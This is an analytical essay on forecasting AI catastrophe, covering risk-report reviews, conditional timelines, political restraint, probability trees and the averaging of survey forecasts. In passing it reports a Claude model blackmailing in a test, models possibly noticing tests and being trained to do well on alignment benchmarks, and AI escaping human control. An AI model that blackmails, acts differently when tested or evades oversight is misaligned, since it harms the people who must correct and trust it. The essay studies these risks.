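Anthropic judged in August 2026 that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal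 version of the report.

Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but provides almost no evidence about later ones. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether alignment is easy or hard, so its harmlessness shouldn't change a forecaster's view of which is true. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities.

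This kind of reassurance also weakens as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate risk, from AI that automates AI research. It agrees that the July models posed little danger but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

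Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that current models have no severe hidden misalignment. Its argument therefore depends partly on results carrying over from earlier models to current ones. The report also lists limitations, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

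A small calculation shows how doubt about carry-over weakens even a good result. All the numbers are illustrative. A forecaster gives a 50% chance that aligning very capable systems is hard. A present model then passes a demanding test. If results on present models carry over, a pass is three times as likely when alignment is easy as when it is hard, so the chance that alignment is hard falls to 25%. If results don't carry over, a pass means nothing and the chance stays at 50%. The forecaster gives carry-over a 30% chance, and the new credence is

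0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 42.5%

A test result that would halve the credence if taken at face value therefore lowers it by only 7.5 percentage points, from 50% to 42.5%. A failure that was three times as likely when alignment is hard would raise it by the same amount, to 57.5%.

More tests of the same kind soon stop helping. Even if they proved that alignment is easy whenever results carry over, the forecaster would still have a 35% credence that it is hard (0.7 × 50%), as long as the tests gave no evidence about whether results carry over. Evidence about carry-over could help more, since raising its probability from 30% to 60% would reduce the credence after a single passed test from 42.5% to 35%. Researchers could collect such evidence by publishing predictions of how a training method will work on the next, larger generation of models and checking them when the models arrive.

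But the checks have to be trustworthy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the models were just trained to do well on them. A forecaster who counts each good score as independent evidence would soon become far too confident.

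### What a forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves out

Many forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its dates hold if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed no slowdowns. They decided that a forecast with a clear condition is more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are.

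That is a reasonable choice for people who study the technology. Someone who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the missing part:

P(by date t) = P(no slowdown) × P(by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by t, given a slowdown)

Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. If a reader thinks a serious slowdown before then has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the 50% to 20%, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

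The second set of dates is harder to estimate, because the effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts. A slowdown that began in January 2028 and halved the pace of progress from then on would move Lifland's median from January 2030 to January 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 wouldn't move, because it falls before the slowdown, but the date by which he was 90% confident the milestone would arrive would move from April 2030 to July 2032. Adding a fixed number of years to every date would therefore be wrong, because a slowdown affects only the dates after it starts and delays later dates more.

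A slowdown could also change the speed of takeoff afterwards. If companies hold back on training while chip factories keep running, unused computing power will build up, and progress after the slowdown might be faster than it would have been without one. Limits on chips as well as training would avoid this. Forecasters therefore have to consider what kind of slowdown is likely, as well as how likely one is.

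The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Cotra reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, so strictly the condition is already not met. The slowdown may be too small to matter to dates several years away, but anyone who uses those dates has to decide how large a slowdown would be too large for them to still apply.

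Forecasts of catastrophe often carry the same condition. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but they also argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert this. Quoting the forecast without the policy response makes it look unconditional. This omission is worse here than in forecasts of dates, because the forecast was meant to persuade governments to keep the condition from being met.

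### How open the political response still is

A forecast of human outcomes needs a definition of restraint that people could later check. Restraint could mean that the companies and governments in charge of the most advanced AI deliberately cut its pace of development by at least half for at least a year around the time of takeoff. Nothing that happened in 2026 meets that definition, but several events changed how likely restraint seems.

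The US government has so far asked AI companies to adopt safety procedures, but not to slow down. President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments don't limit how capable a model may become, but they could make it easier to slow down later, since any agreement to do so would need people inside and outside the companies who can check what the companies are doing.

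Congress is also paying more attention. On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president described recent incidents involving AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A hearing is weak evidence that Congress will pass a law, and even weaker evidence that such a law would slow development.

Some of the companies have gone further than the government. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered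 to work together. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two leading rivals are now discussing limits in public, which is a real change, but they don't agree on what to limit.

Anthropic has also limited one of its own products. While training the model behind Claude Fable 5.2, the company says, it held back the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). In areas such as improving the design of language models, Fable 5.2 is only about as good as the older Opus 5.5. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to hinder competitors, and Breunig thinks it could have both motives. For a forecaster, the motive matters less than whether other companies do the same, because if they don't, Anthropic's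 restraint mostly changes which company is in the lead.

Verification is a serious obstacle to any agreement. Dario Amodei proposed in September that each leading company give outside evaluators such as METR employee-level access to check its commitments, and said that Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, is too closely tied to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point is the strongest, because a company is most likely to withdraw access when slowing down has become expensive. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove in the first place, and that durably reducing the risk will probably take industry-wide standards, including in other countries.

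There is little basis for a precise probability of restraint. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but that would be a much weaker form of restraint, because the company could go on developing and using the system internally. Companies and governments haven't yet decided what they will do, so the evidence so far doesn't justify treating restraint as nearly certain or nearly impossible.

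Takeoff speed affects the chance of restraint, though the direction isn't obvious. Laws and treaties take years, so a takeoff lasting only months leaves little time for them. But fast progress is also alarming. Cotra says that recent incidents and an apparent acceleration led a number of researchers and industry leaders to conclude that development should slow soon. A takeoff that begins slowly enough for people to notice and then speeds up might produce a stronger response than one that is gradual throughout.

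### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of AI catastrophe can affect the outcome, because some of its readers could prevent the catastrophe.

Take an illustrative case in which the risk is 30% without restraint and 10% with it. One widely respected forecaster publishes a probability p, and the chance of restraint is then twice p, so a published 30% produces a 60% chance of restraint. But in that case the true risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, and the published 30% is too high. Publishing 18% instead would produce only a 36% chance of restraint and a true risk of about 23%. The only forecast that stays correct after people have read it satisfies

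p = 30% − 20% × 2p

which gives p ≈ 21%.

Forecasters can't solve this equation in practice because they don't know how readers will respond, but it shows why a true warning can look like a mistake afterwards. If a forecaster publishes 30% and companies slow down because of it, there will most likely be no catastrophe, and the forecaster will score worse than someone who said 5%. Scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

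Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Someone who persuades investors that AGI is near may attract money that speeds its development, and a government that expects a fast takeoff may decide that it has to develop AGI first. The same forecast can lead some readers to help bring about what it predicts and others to help prevent it, so even the direction of its overall effect is uncertain.

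Forecasts about AI can also affect how AI behaves, because language models learn from text that includes stories and predictions about AI. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail in a test came partly from such text, because the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles, with an emphasis on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Widely read scenarios of AI takeover may therefore make models slightly more likely to act them out. Any one forecast probably has a tiny effect. The experiment used millions of tokens that Anthropic had written for the purpose, and developers can add similar material to outweigh the darker stories.

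A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing two conditional probabilities, one with restraint and one without. These depend much less on who reads them, because readers mainly influence whether there is restraint. A forecaster who also publishes an overall probability should say whether it accounts for how people will respond to its publication.

### Combining takeoff, restraint and alignment

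The probability tree below combines these judgements, using illustrative inputs. A fast takeoff goes from automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a year, and every other takeoff counts as slow. Restraint has the definition given earlier, and a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of AI, whether or not they survive. The chance of a fast takeoff is set at 40%. The chance of restraint is set at 20% if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow, on the view that the shorter time in a fast takeoff makes restraint less likely by more than the greater alarm makes it more likely.

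| Takeoff and response | Chance of this branch | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with restraint | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Fast, without restraint | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | 35% | 11.2% |
| Slow, with restraint | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Slow, without restraint | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

The 16% is the chance of a catastrophe if a takeoff happens. Someone who gives a 70% chance to a takeoff by 2060 would put the chance that one starts by then and leads to a catastrophe at about 11%.

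The probabilities in the third column depend partly on alignment. The 35%, for instance, could come from a 50% chance that alignment is hard, a 60% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. In the earlier calculation, a passed test reduced the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 42.5%, which would reduce this 35% to about 31%. Catastrophe is more likely with a fast takeoff partly because people have less time to find and fix alignment failures, so the tree already includes some of the dependence between speed and alignment.

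Seventy percent of the total risk comes from the branch with a fast takeoff and no restraint. Restraint also helps most when takeoff is fast, lowering the risk by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 when it is slow. The total therefore depends little on whether a fast takeoff makes restraint more or less likely. If alarm encourages restraint more than lack of time prevents it, so that restraint has a 50% chance with a fast takeoff and 20% with a slow one, the total is still 15%, because restraint is less common overall but happens more often where it helps most.

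The tree also shows how conditional forecasts can mislead. Among the cases without restraint, the chance of catastrophe is (11.2 + 3.0) ÷ 62, or about 23%. But if restraint were impossible, the overall chance would be 20%. The first figure is higher because restraint is rarer when takeoff is fast, so the absence of restraint is evidence of a fast takeoff. The same effect makes restraint look more useful than it is. The chance of catastrophe is about 5% in the cases with restraint, which is 18 points lower than in the cases without it. Making restraint certain instead of impossible would lower the overall chance by only 13 points, and this is the figure a government needs when deciding whether to act.

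### Which input moves the total most

Changing one input at a time and leaving the others alone gives these results.

| Input | Range | Total chance of catastrophe | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 10% to 70% | 8.5% to 23.5% | 15 points |
| Restraint | certain to absent | 7.2% to 20% | 12.8 points |
| All four catastrophe probabilities | halved to doubled | 8% to 32% | 24 points |

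The catastrophe probabilities come first, but this ranking depends on the ranges, so each range needs a justification.

The range for takeoff, 10% to 70%, is based on two models. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. Davidson and Houlden's model gave about a 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten years of progress. These are different events, and both models omit things that could make takeoff faster or slower, so the range leaves some room on either side of their estimates. A range from 0% to 100% would make the total run from 6% to 31%. That 25-point spread would be enough to rank takeoff speed first among the uncertainties, but hardly anyone has the evidence to justify either 0% or 100%.

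The range for restraint uses the extremes, so it shows the most that politics could matter in this tree. That is useful to someone deciding whether to work on politics, but it exaggerates how much a forecaster's present doubt about politics adds to the uncertainty. Halving both restraint probabilities, to 10% and 25%, gives a total of 18%, while raising them to 40% and 75% gives 13%. Across these more realistic values, restraint changes the total by only about five points.

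Halving and doubling the catastrophe probabilities gives a plausible range for one person who has thought about alignment and remains unsure, but that range is far too narrow to cover the disagreement between people. The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's steps multiply to 0.2%, and Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%. Scaling the probabilities can't cover a range that wide, because tripling the 35% would give more than 100%. Scaling the odds instead avoids this problem. Dividing the odds of catastrophe in every branch by four gives a total of about 5%, and multiplying them by four gives about 37%. A more confident forecaster might vary the probabilities by only a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The total then ranges from about 11% to 24%, and takeoff speed becomes the most influential input.

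Moving all four catastrophe probabilities together assumes that the same doubt about alignment affects every branch. This is mostly right, since alignment can't be easy in one branch and hard in another just because governments acted differently. But evidence that alignment is hard would probably also make restraint more likely. If the catastrophe probabilities double and the chances of restraint rise to 40% and 75% in response, the total probability of catastrophe is about 26% instead of 32%. That response would offset more than a third of the increase, if the warning signs appear early enough and people believe them.

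## Averaging over parameters and allowing for a wrong model

Testing inputs one at a time shows which matter most. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to average over the values the inputs might take, and then allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Averaging is mostly arithmetic, though different kinds of average can give very different answers. Allowing for a wrong model depends much more on judgement.

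### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each could be anything from 0.1 to 1. Suppose also that the six values are independent and *log-uniform*, which means that two ranges are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.4 and 0.8.

The mean of each value is (1 − 0.1) ÷ ln 10, or about 0.391, and its median is √0.1, or about 0.316. Multiplying six of them widens the gap:

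mean of the product = 0.391⁶ ≈ 0.36%

median of the product = 0.316⁶ ≈ 0.10%

Suppose a risk is the product of two steps' probabilities, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. The risk is then 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.1 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The median is 0.1, but the mean is about 0.30, because two high values raise it far more than two low values reduce it. If there are six steps and each probability is log-uniform between 0.1 and 1, about 78% of combinations give a risk below the mean. With twelve such steps, the mean is about 13 times the median.

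The mean is the probability of the catastrophe. If we drew the six values this way for each of 100,000 worlds, the catastrophe would happen in about 360 of them. The median of 0.10% means only that half of the combinations give a lower risk.

### When doubt about a parameter changes the probability

The best-known use of this kind of analysis is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), on why we see no sign of other civilisations when common estimates imply that there should be many. In its simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each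 factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. The chance of an empty galaxy rises because all the stars share the same uncertain factors, so a few low values can make life rare everywhere.

Sandberg and colleagues also built "synthetic" estimates from the published literature by picking one published value at random for each factor and multiplying the values. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100, but about 30% of the estimates were below one. An empty galaxy would therefore not astonish someone who looked at the whole distribution rather than only the mean.

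Uncertainty about a yearly risk has a similar effect. A known risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, its mean is still 1%, but the risk over the century is 9.5% in one case and 85% in the other. The average is 47%, so a forecaster who replaced the uncertain rate with its mean would overstate the risk over the century.

This doesn't happen with a single chain of independent steps, because the mean of the product equals the product of the means. A forecaster can replace each uncertain probability with its mean and get the right answer.

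### How a survey produced an estimate of 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the synthetic method to AI. Bates surveyed 42 people recruited through websites where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps with two main changes. Respondents assumed that AGI would be invented, and an extra step excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI.

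A computer then produced 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by drawing one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. Bates's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%. Just over half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, so Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. About 5% of the forecasts were 50% or higher.

The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

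The 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. This method converts each forecast p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. (Bates used a close approximation because the computer couldn't handle the root.) The table compares this figure with other averages of the same survey, including some that Bates calculated later in reply to readers.

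| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply the steps | 9.7% |
| Synthetic forecasts, arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Synthetic forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

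Bates presented the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. But drawing the answers at random barely changed the arithmetic mean (9.7% versus 9.6%), as expected when the draws are independent. The fall from 9.6% to 1.6% comes entirely from switching to a different average.

Switching to the geometric mean of odds is hard to justify for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Out of 1,000 such cases, about 250 will end badly, so the probability is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and an insurer who charged for a 9% risk would collect far too little to cover the claims. Bates replied that both averages leave out the distribution, which was the essay's main subject, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The geometric mean may still be a good way to pool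 different people's opinions, which is a separate problem.

The geometric mean of odds also depends heavily on answers near zero. A single forecast of zero would make the average zero, so Bates replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The claim about low-risk worlds is also weak because each synthetic forecast mixes different people's opinions, and there is no reason the spread of those mixtures should match the spread of ways the world might be. Suppose one person gives a 50% risk because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Another also gives 50%, but thinks the outcome depends on luck however hard alignment is. Only the first believes there is a good chance that we live in a low-risk world,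 yet both give the survey the same answer.

Bates makes a better argument for using the distribution to choose research. A homeowner might face a yearly fire risk of either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired the house. Finding out who did the work is more useful than preparing for the average of the two risks, which no house has. In the survey, one of the steps that best separated low-risk from high-risk forecasts was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity, and Bates thought researchers had neglected that question.

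### Answers that go together

Synthetic forecasts combine answers from different people as if a person's answer to one question were unrelated to their answer to the next, which can distort the result. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 possible mixtures contain at least one 10%.

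The real survey had a weaker version of this problem. Bates found more positive than negative correlations between the answers, as one would expect if some people are generally more optimistic than others. Keeping each person's answers together raised the mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. That difference is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from unanswered questions, which the two methods treat differently.

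Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why the answers are correlated. If pessimists understand some fact about AI that affects every step, mixing their answers with other people's loses that information. Mixing does less harm if they are just gloomy by temperament. A forecaster who can't tell which is true should at least report the results with and without mixing.

### Changing the form of the model

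All these calculations use the same chain of six steps. Bates tested a shorter chain by merging some steps. This reduced the number of extremely low forecasts but hardly changed the headline estimate. The test still used a chain structure, however, and asking about the steps required for safety instead could have reversed the conclusion.

Bates examined the structure of the model in a follow-up essay for the 2023 contest. Carlsmith's steps don't include a date by which researchers might solve alignment. In the survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median for solving alignment was 2060, so in a model using only medians, the solution would always arrive slightly too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first.

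Each simulation in the new model draws dates from the survey and records whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war comes first. Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, so that any change in the result would come from the timing. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

A single change to the model's form therefore removed about a third of the risk. The 6.7% figure deserves less confidence. Part of the reduction came from other disasters happening first, which doesn't make people safer. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment once and completely. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the steps, in which case including the race counts it twice. Bates also found that the timing made much less difference when the catastrophe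 came early. Many forecasters now expect very capable AI decades before those survey dates, so the same correction would probably be smaller today.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Trying out other forms of a model helps only with flaws that someone has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule that also covers the rest. They point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. The full probability of a catastrophe X is

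P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

As an illustration, take a model that gives a risk of 0.1%. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The total is

0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%

The possibility of a flaw contributes about 85% of the total. A more precise calculation would barely change the total, which would still be 0.5% even if the model gave a risk of zero.

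The correction matters most when the model gives a very low or very high probability. If there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is, an estimate of 0.1% rises to 2.1%, while an estimate of 15% rises only to 15.5%. An estimate of 90% falls to 83%. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are between 5% and 50%, where an ordinary chance of error changes little. The correction matters much more for forecasts that multiply a long chain of steps to get a risk of a fraction of a percent.

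Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw in a calculation by looking separately at its theory, the model built from that theory and the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete: nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Arithmetic errors are also surprisingly common. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

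The chance that an argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. If a forecaster gives a takeoff model 90%, 80% and 95% (again as an illustration), the product is 68%, leaving a 32% chance of a flaw. None of those figures seems unreasonably low. The AI Futures Project has already had to fix a bug in one model and add retraining time to the next. The theory is also in some doubt, since Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

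### Setting the risk if the model is wrong

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be, even for the physics experiments they studied. The table shows how much this estimate matters when a model gives a risk of 0.1%.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk of 1% if flawed | Risk of 5% if flawed | Risk of 20% if flawed |
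|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.59% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 0.37% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

One starting point is the probability the forecaster would have given without the model, perhaps from a survey or a comparison with past technologies. This needs care, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory relied on an analysis that put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in the report. It had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

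It also helps to list the model's possible flaws and estimate the risk if each one is present. The 5% in the worked example might come from a 4% chance that the model omits a route to catastrophe, which would make the risk 12%, and a 6% chance of some other flaw, which would make it 0.5%. The average over the 10% of cases with a flaw is then 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or about 5%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the missing route, so the forecaster knows what to investigate next.

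Without such reasons, someone could use the rule to make almost any disaster seem worth worrying about. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", objects to assigning a strong and implausible claim a probability such as 1% without much new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to make the claim seem important. The post argues that such probabilities need extensive argument. Ord and colleagues consider a related worry, that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They answer that when there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, *not* doing it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out.

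For AI, the objection is fair when someone chooses the 5% only because it sounds modest. It is weaker when the forecaster can name a mechanism and defend its probability, as with the missing route. Critics of the rule also have to choose a number. If they ignore a possible flaw, they are in effect assuming that the risk would be the same if the model were wrong, which also needs an argument.

Another way to reduce the problem is to find a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the total in the worked example falls from 0.59% to about 0.15%. In particle physics, separate arguments can rest on different evidence, such as the theory of black holes and the observed lifespans of stars. Arguments about AI often share evidence and assumptions, so a second one usually helps less than this calculation suggests.

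### How forecasters adjust their models' results

Forecasters seldom use the formula explicitly. They usually start with the model's output and adjust it by judgement to account for what the model leaves out. The result is called an *all-things-considered forecast*.

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. But he adjusted takeoff to be faster, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model left out AI's help with designing and making chips, which he thought could matter a great deal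 over three years but less over one.

Lifland had a reason to trust his instinct on dates. The team's earlier model had forecast a similar milestone for December 2028, he had moved it to 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made the same kind of adjustment to the newer model's date, moving it from 2030 to 2032, but that has looked worse since. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 he had moved his forecast earlier by roughly a year and a half. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone in their model, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. If they are right, the model's unadjusted date was closer than his.

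His colleague Brendan Halstead made a simpler adjustment in August 2026. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Under the flawed-argument formula, if he gave a 20% chance that the model was wrong, the 2030 figure implies a 20% chance of arrival by then if it is wrong, since 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The 2035 figure implies 40%. Both are plausible for someone who thinks the model is wrong, so the two adjustments are consistent with each other. An adjustment that implied a probability below 0% or above 100% would be too large.

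For takeoff, Halstead wrote the adjustments into the simulation. To allow for AI's help with making hardware, he gave each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal chances. To allow for research steps that nobody can rush, he gave a quarter of the runs a minimum length of six months. The numbers are still guesses, but other people can change them and see how the results change, which they can't do with an intuitive adjustment.

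Possible unknown flaws are a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it earlier or later. Lifland and Halstead both thought unknown problems would mostly cause delays, and complicated projects often run late. But Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Routinely adding two years for unknown problems would have made the most common error of that period worse. The next period could be different, so this isn't a reason to subtract two years instead.

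### Averaging several models

A forecaster with several plausible models can use *Bayesian model averaging*. Each model starts with a weight, which is the forecaster's credence that it is the right one. When data arrive, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The forecast is the weighted average of the models' predictions:

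P(X | data) = Σ P(X | model k, data) × P(model k | data)

The AI Futures Project uses a similar weighted average to combine three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, but the forecasters choose the weights by judgement. Bayesian averaging automatically gives more weight to models that predicted the data well.

Suppose one model gives a 10% yearly chance of a certain kind of AI accident and another gives 20%. With equal weights, the forecast for next year is 15%. If the accident happens in two of the next ten years, the second model's weight rises to 61% and the forecast rises to about 16%, which is a sensible response to so little data.

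Now suppose it happens in five of the ten years. The second model's weight rises to 95% and the forecast to 19.5%, even though five or more accidents had only a 3% chance under that model. A forecaster using the data alone would estimate a yearly chance close to 50%. The average can never exceed 20%, however many accidents happen, because both models' estimates are too low and the method compares the models only with each other.

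AI forecasts are vulnerable to this because the models share so many assumptions. If a forecaster averaged ten takeoff models that all omitted government intervention, the combined forecast would omit it too. More benchmark data would make the weights more precise without revealing the omission. The AI Futures Project's filtering of runs in November had a similar weakness, since all the runs came from one model.

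Two precautions help. One is to check whether even the best model gave the data a reasonable probability, which would have exposed the problem with the accidents. The other is to reserve some weight for "none of these models". Because that option makes no predictions of its own, the forecaster has to guess how likely the data would be if it were true. For example, suppose it starts with a weight of 10%, the listed models together gave a surprising result a 4% chance, and the forecaster guesses that something outside them would have produced it 20% of the time. Its weight then rises to

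(0.1 × 20%) ÷ (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4%) ≈ 36%

That 36% becomes the chance of a flaw used in Ord and colleagues' formula, and the forecaster still has to estimate the risk if there is a flaw.

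## Pooling forecasters who disagree

A forecaster who has averaged over every uncertain input and allowed for a flawed model still has only one person's answer. Other capable people study the same evidence and arrive at probabilities ten or a hundred times higher or lower, so the forecaster has to decide how far to move towards their estimates.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to see whether people with opposing views on catastrophe could persuade each other. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster group then joined a group of experts to debate again and make new forecasts. The organisers offered money for persuading others, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according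 to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the risk from AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

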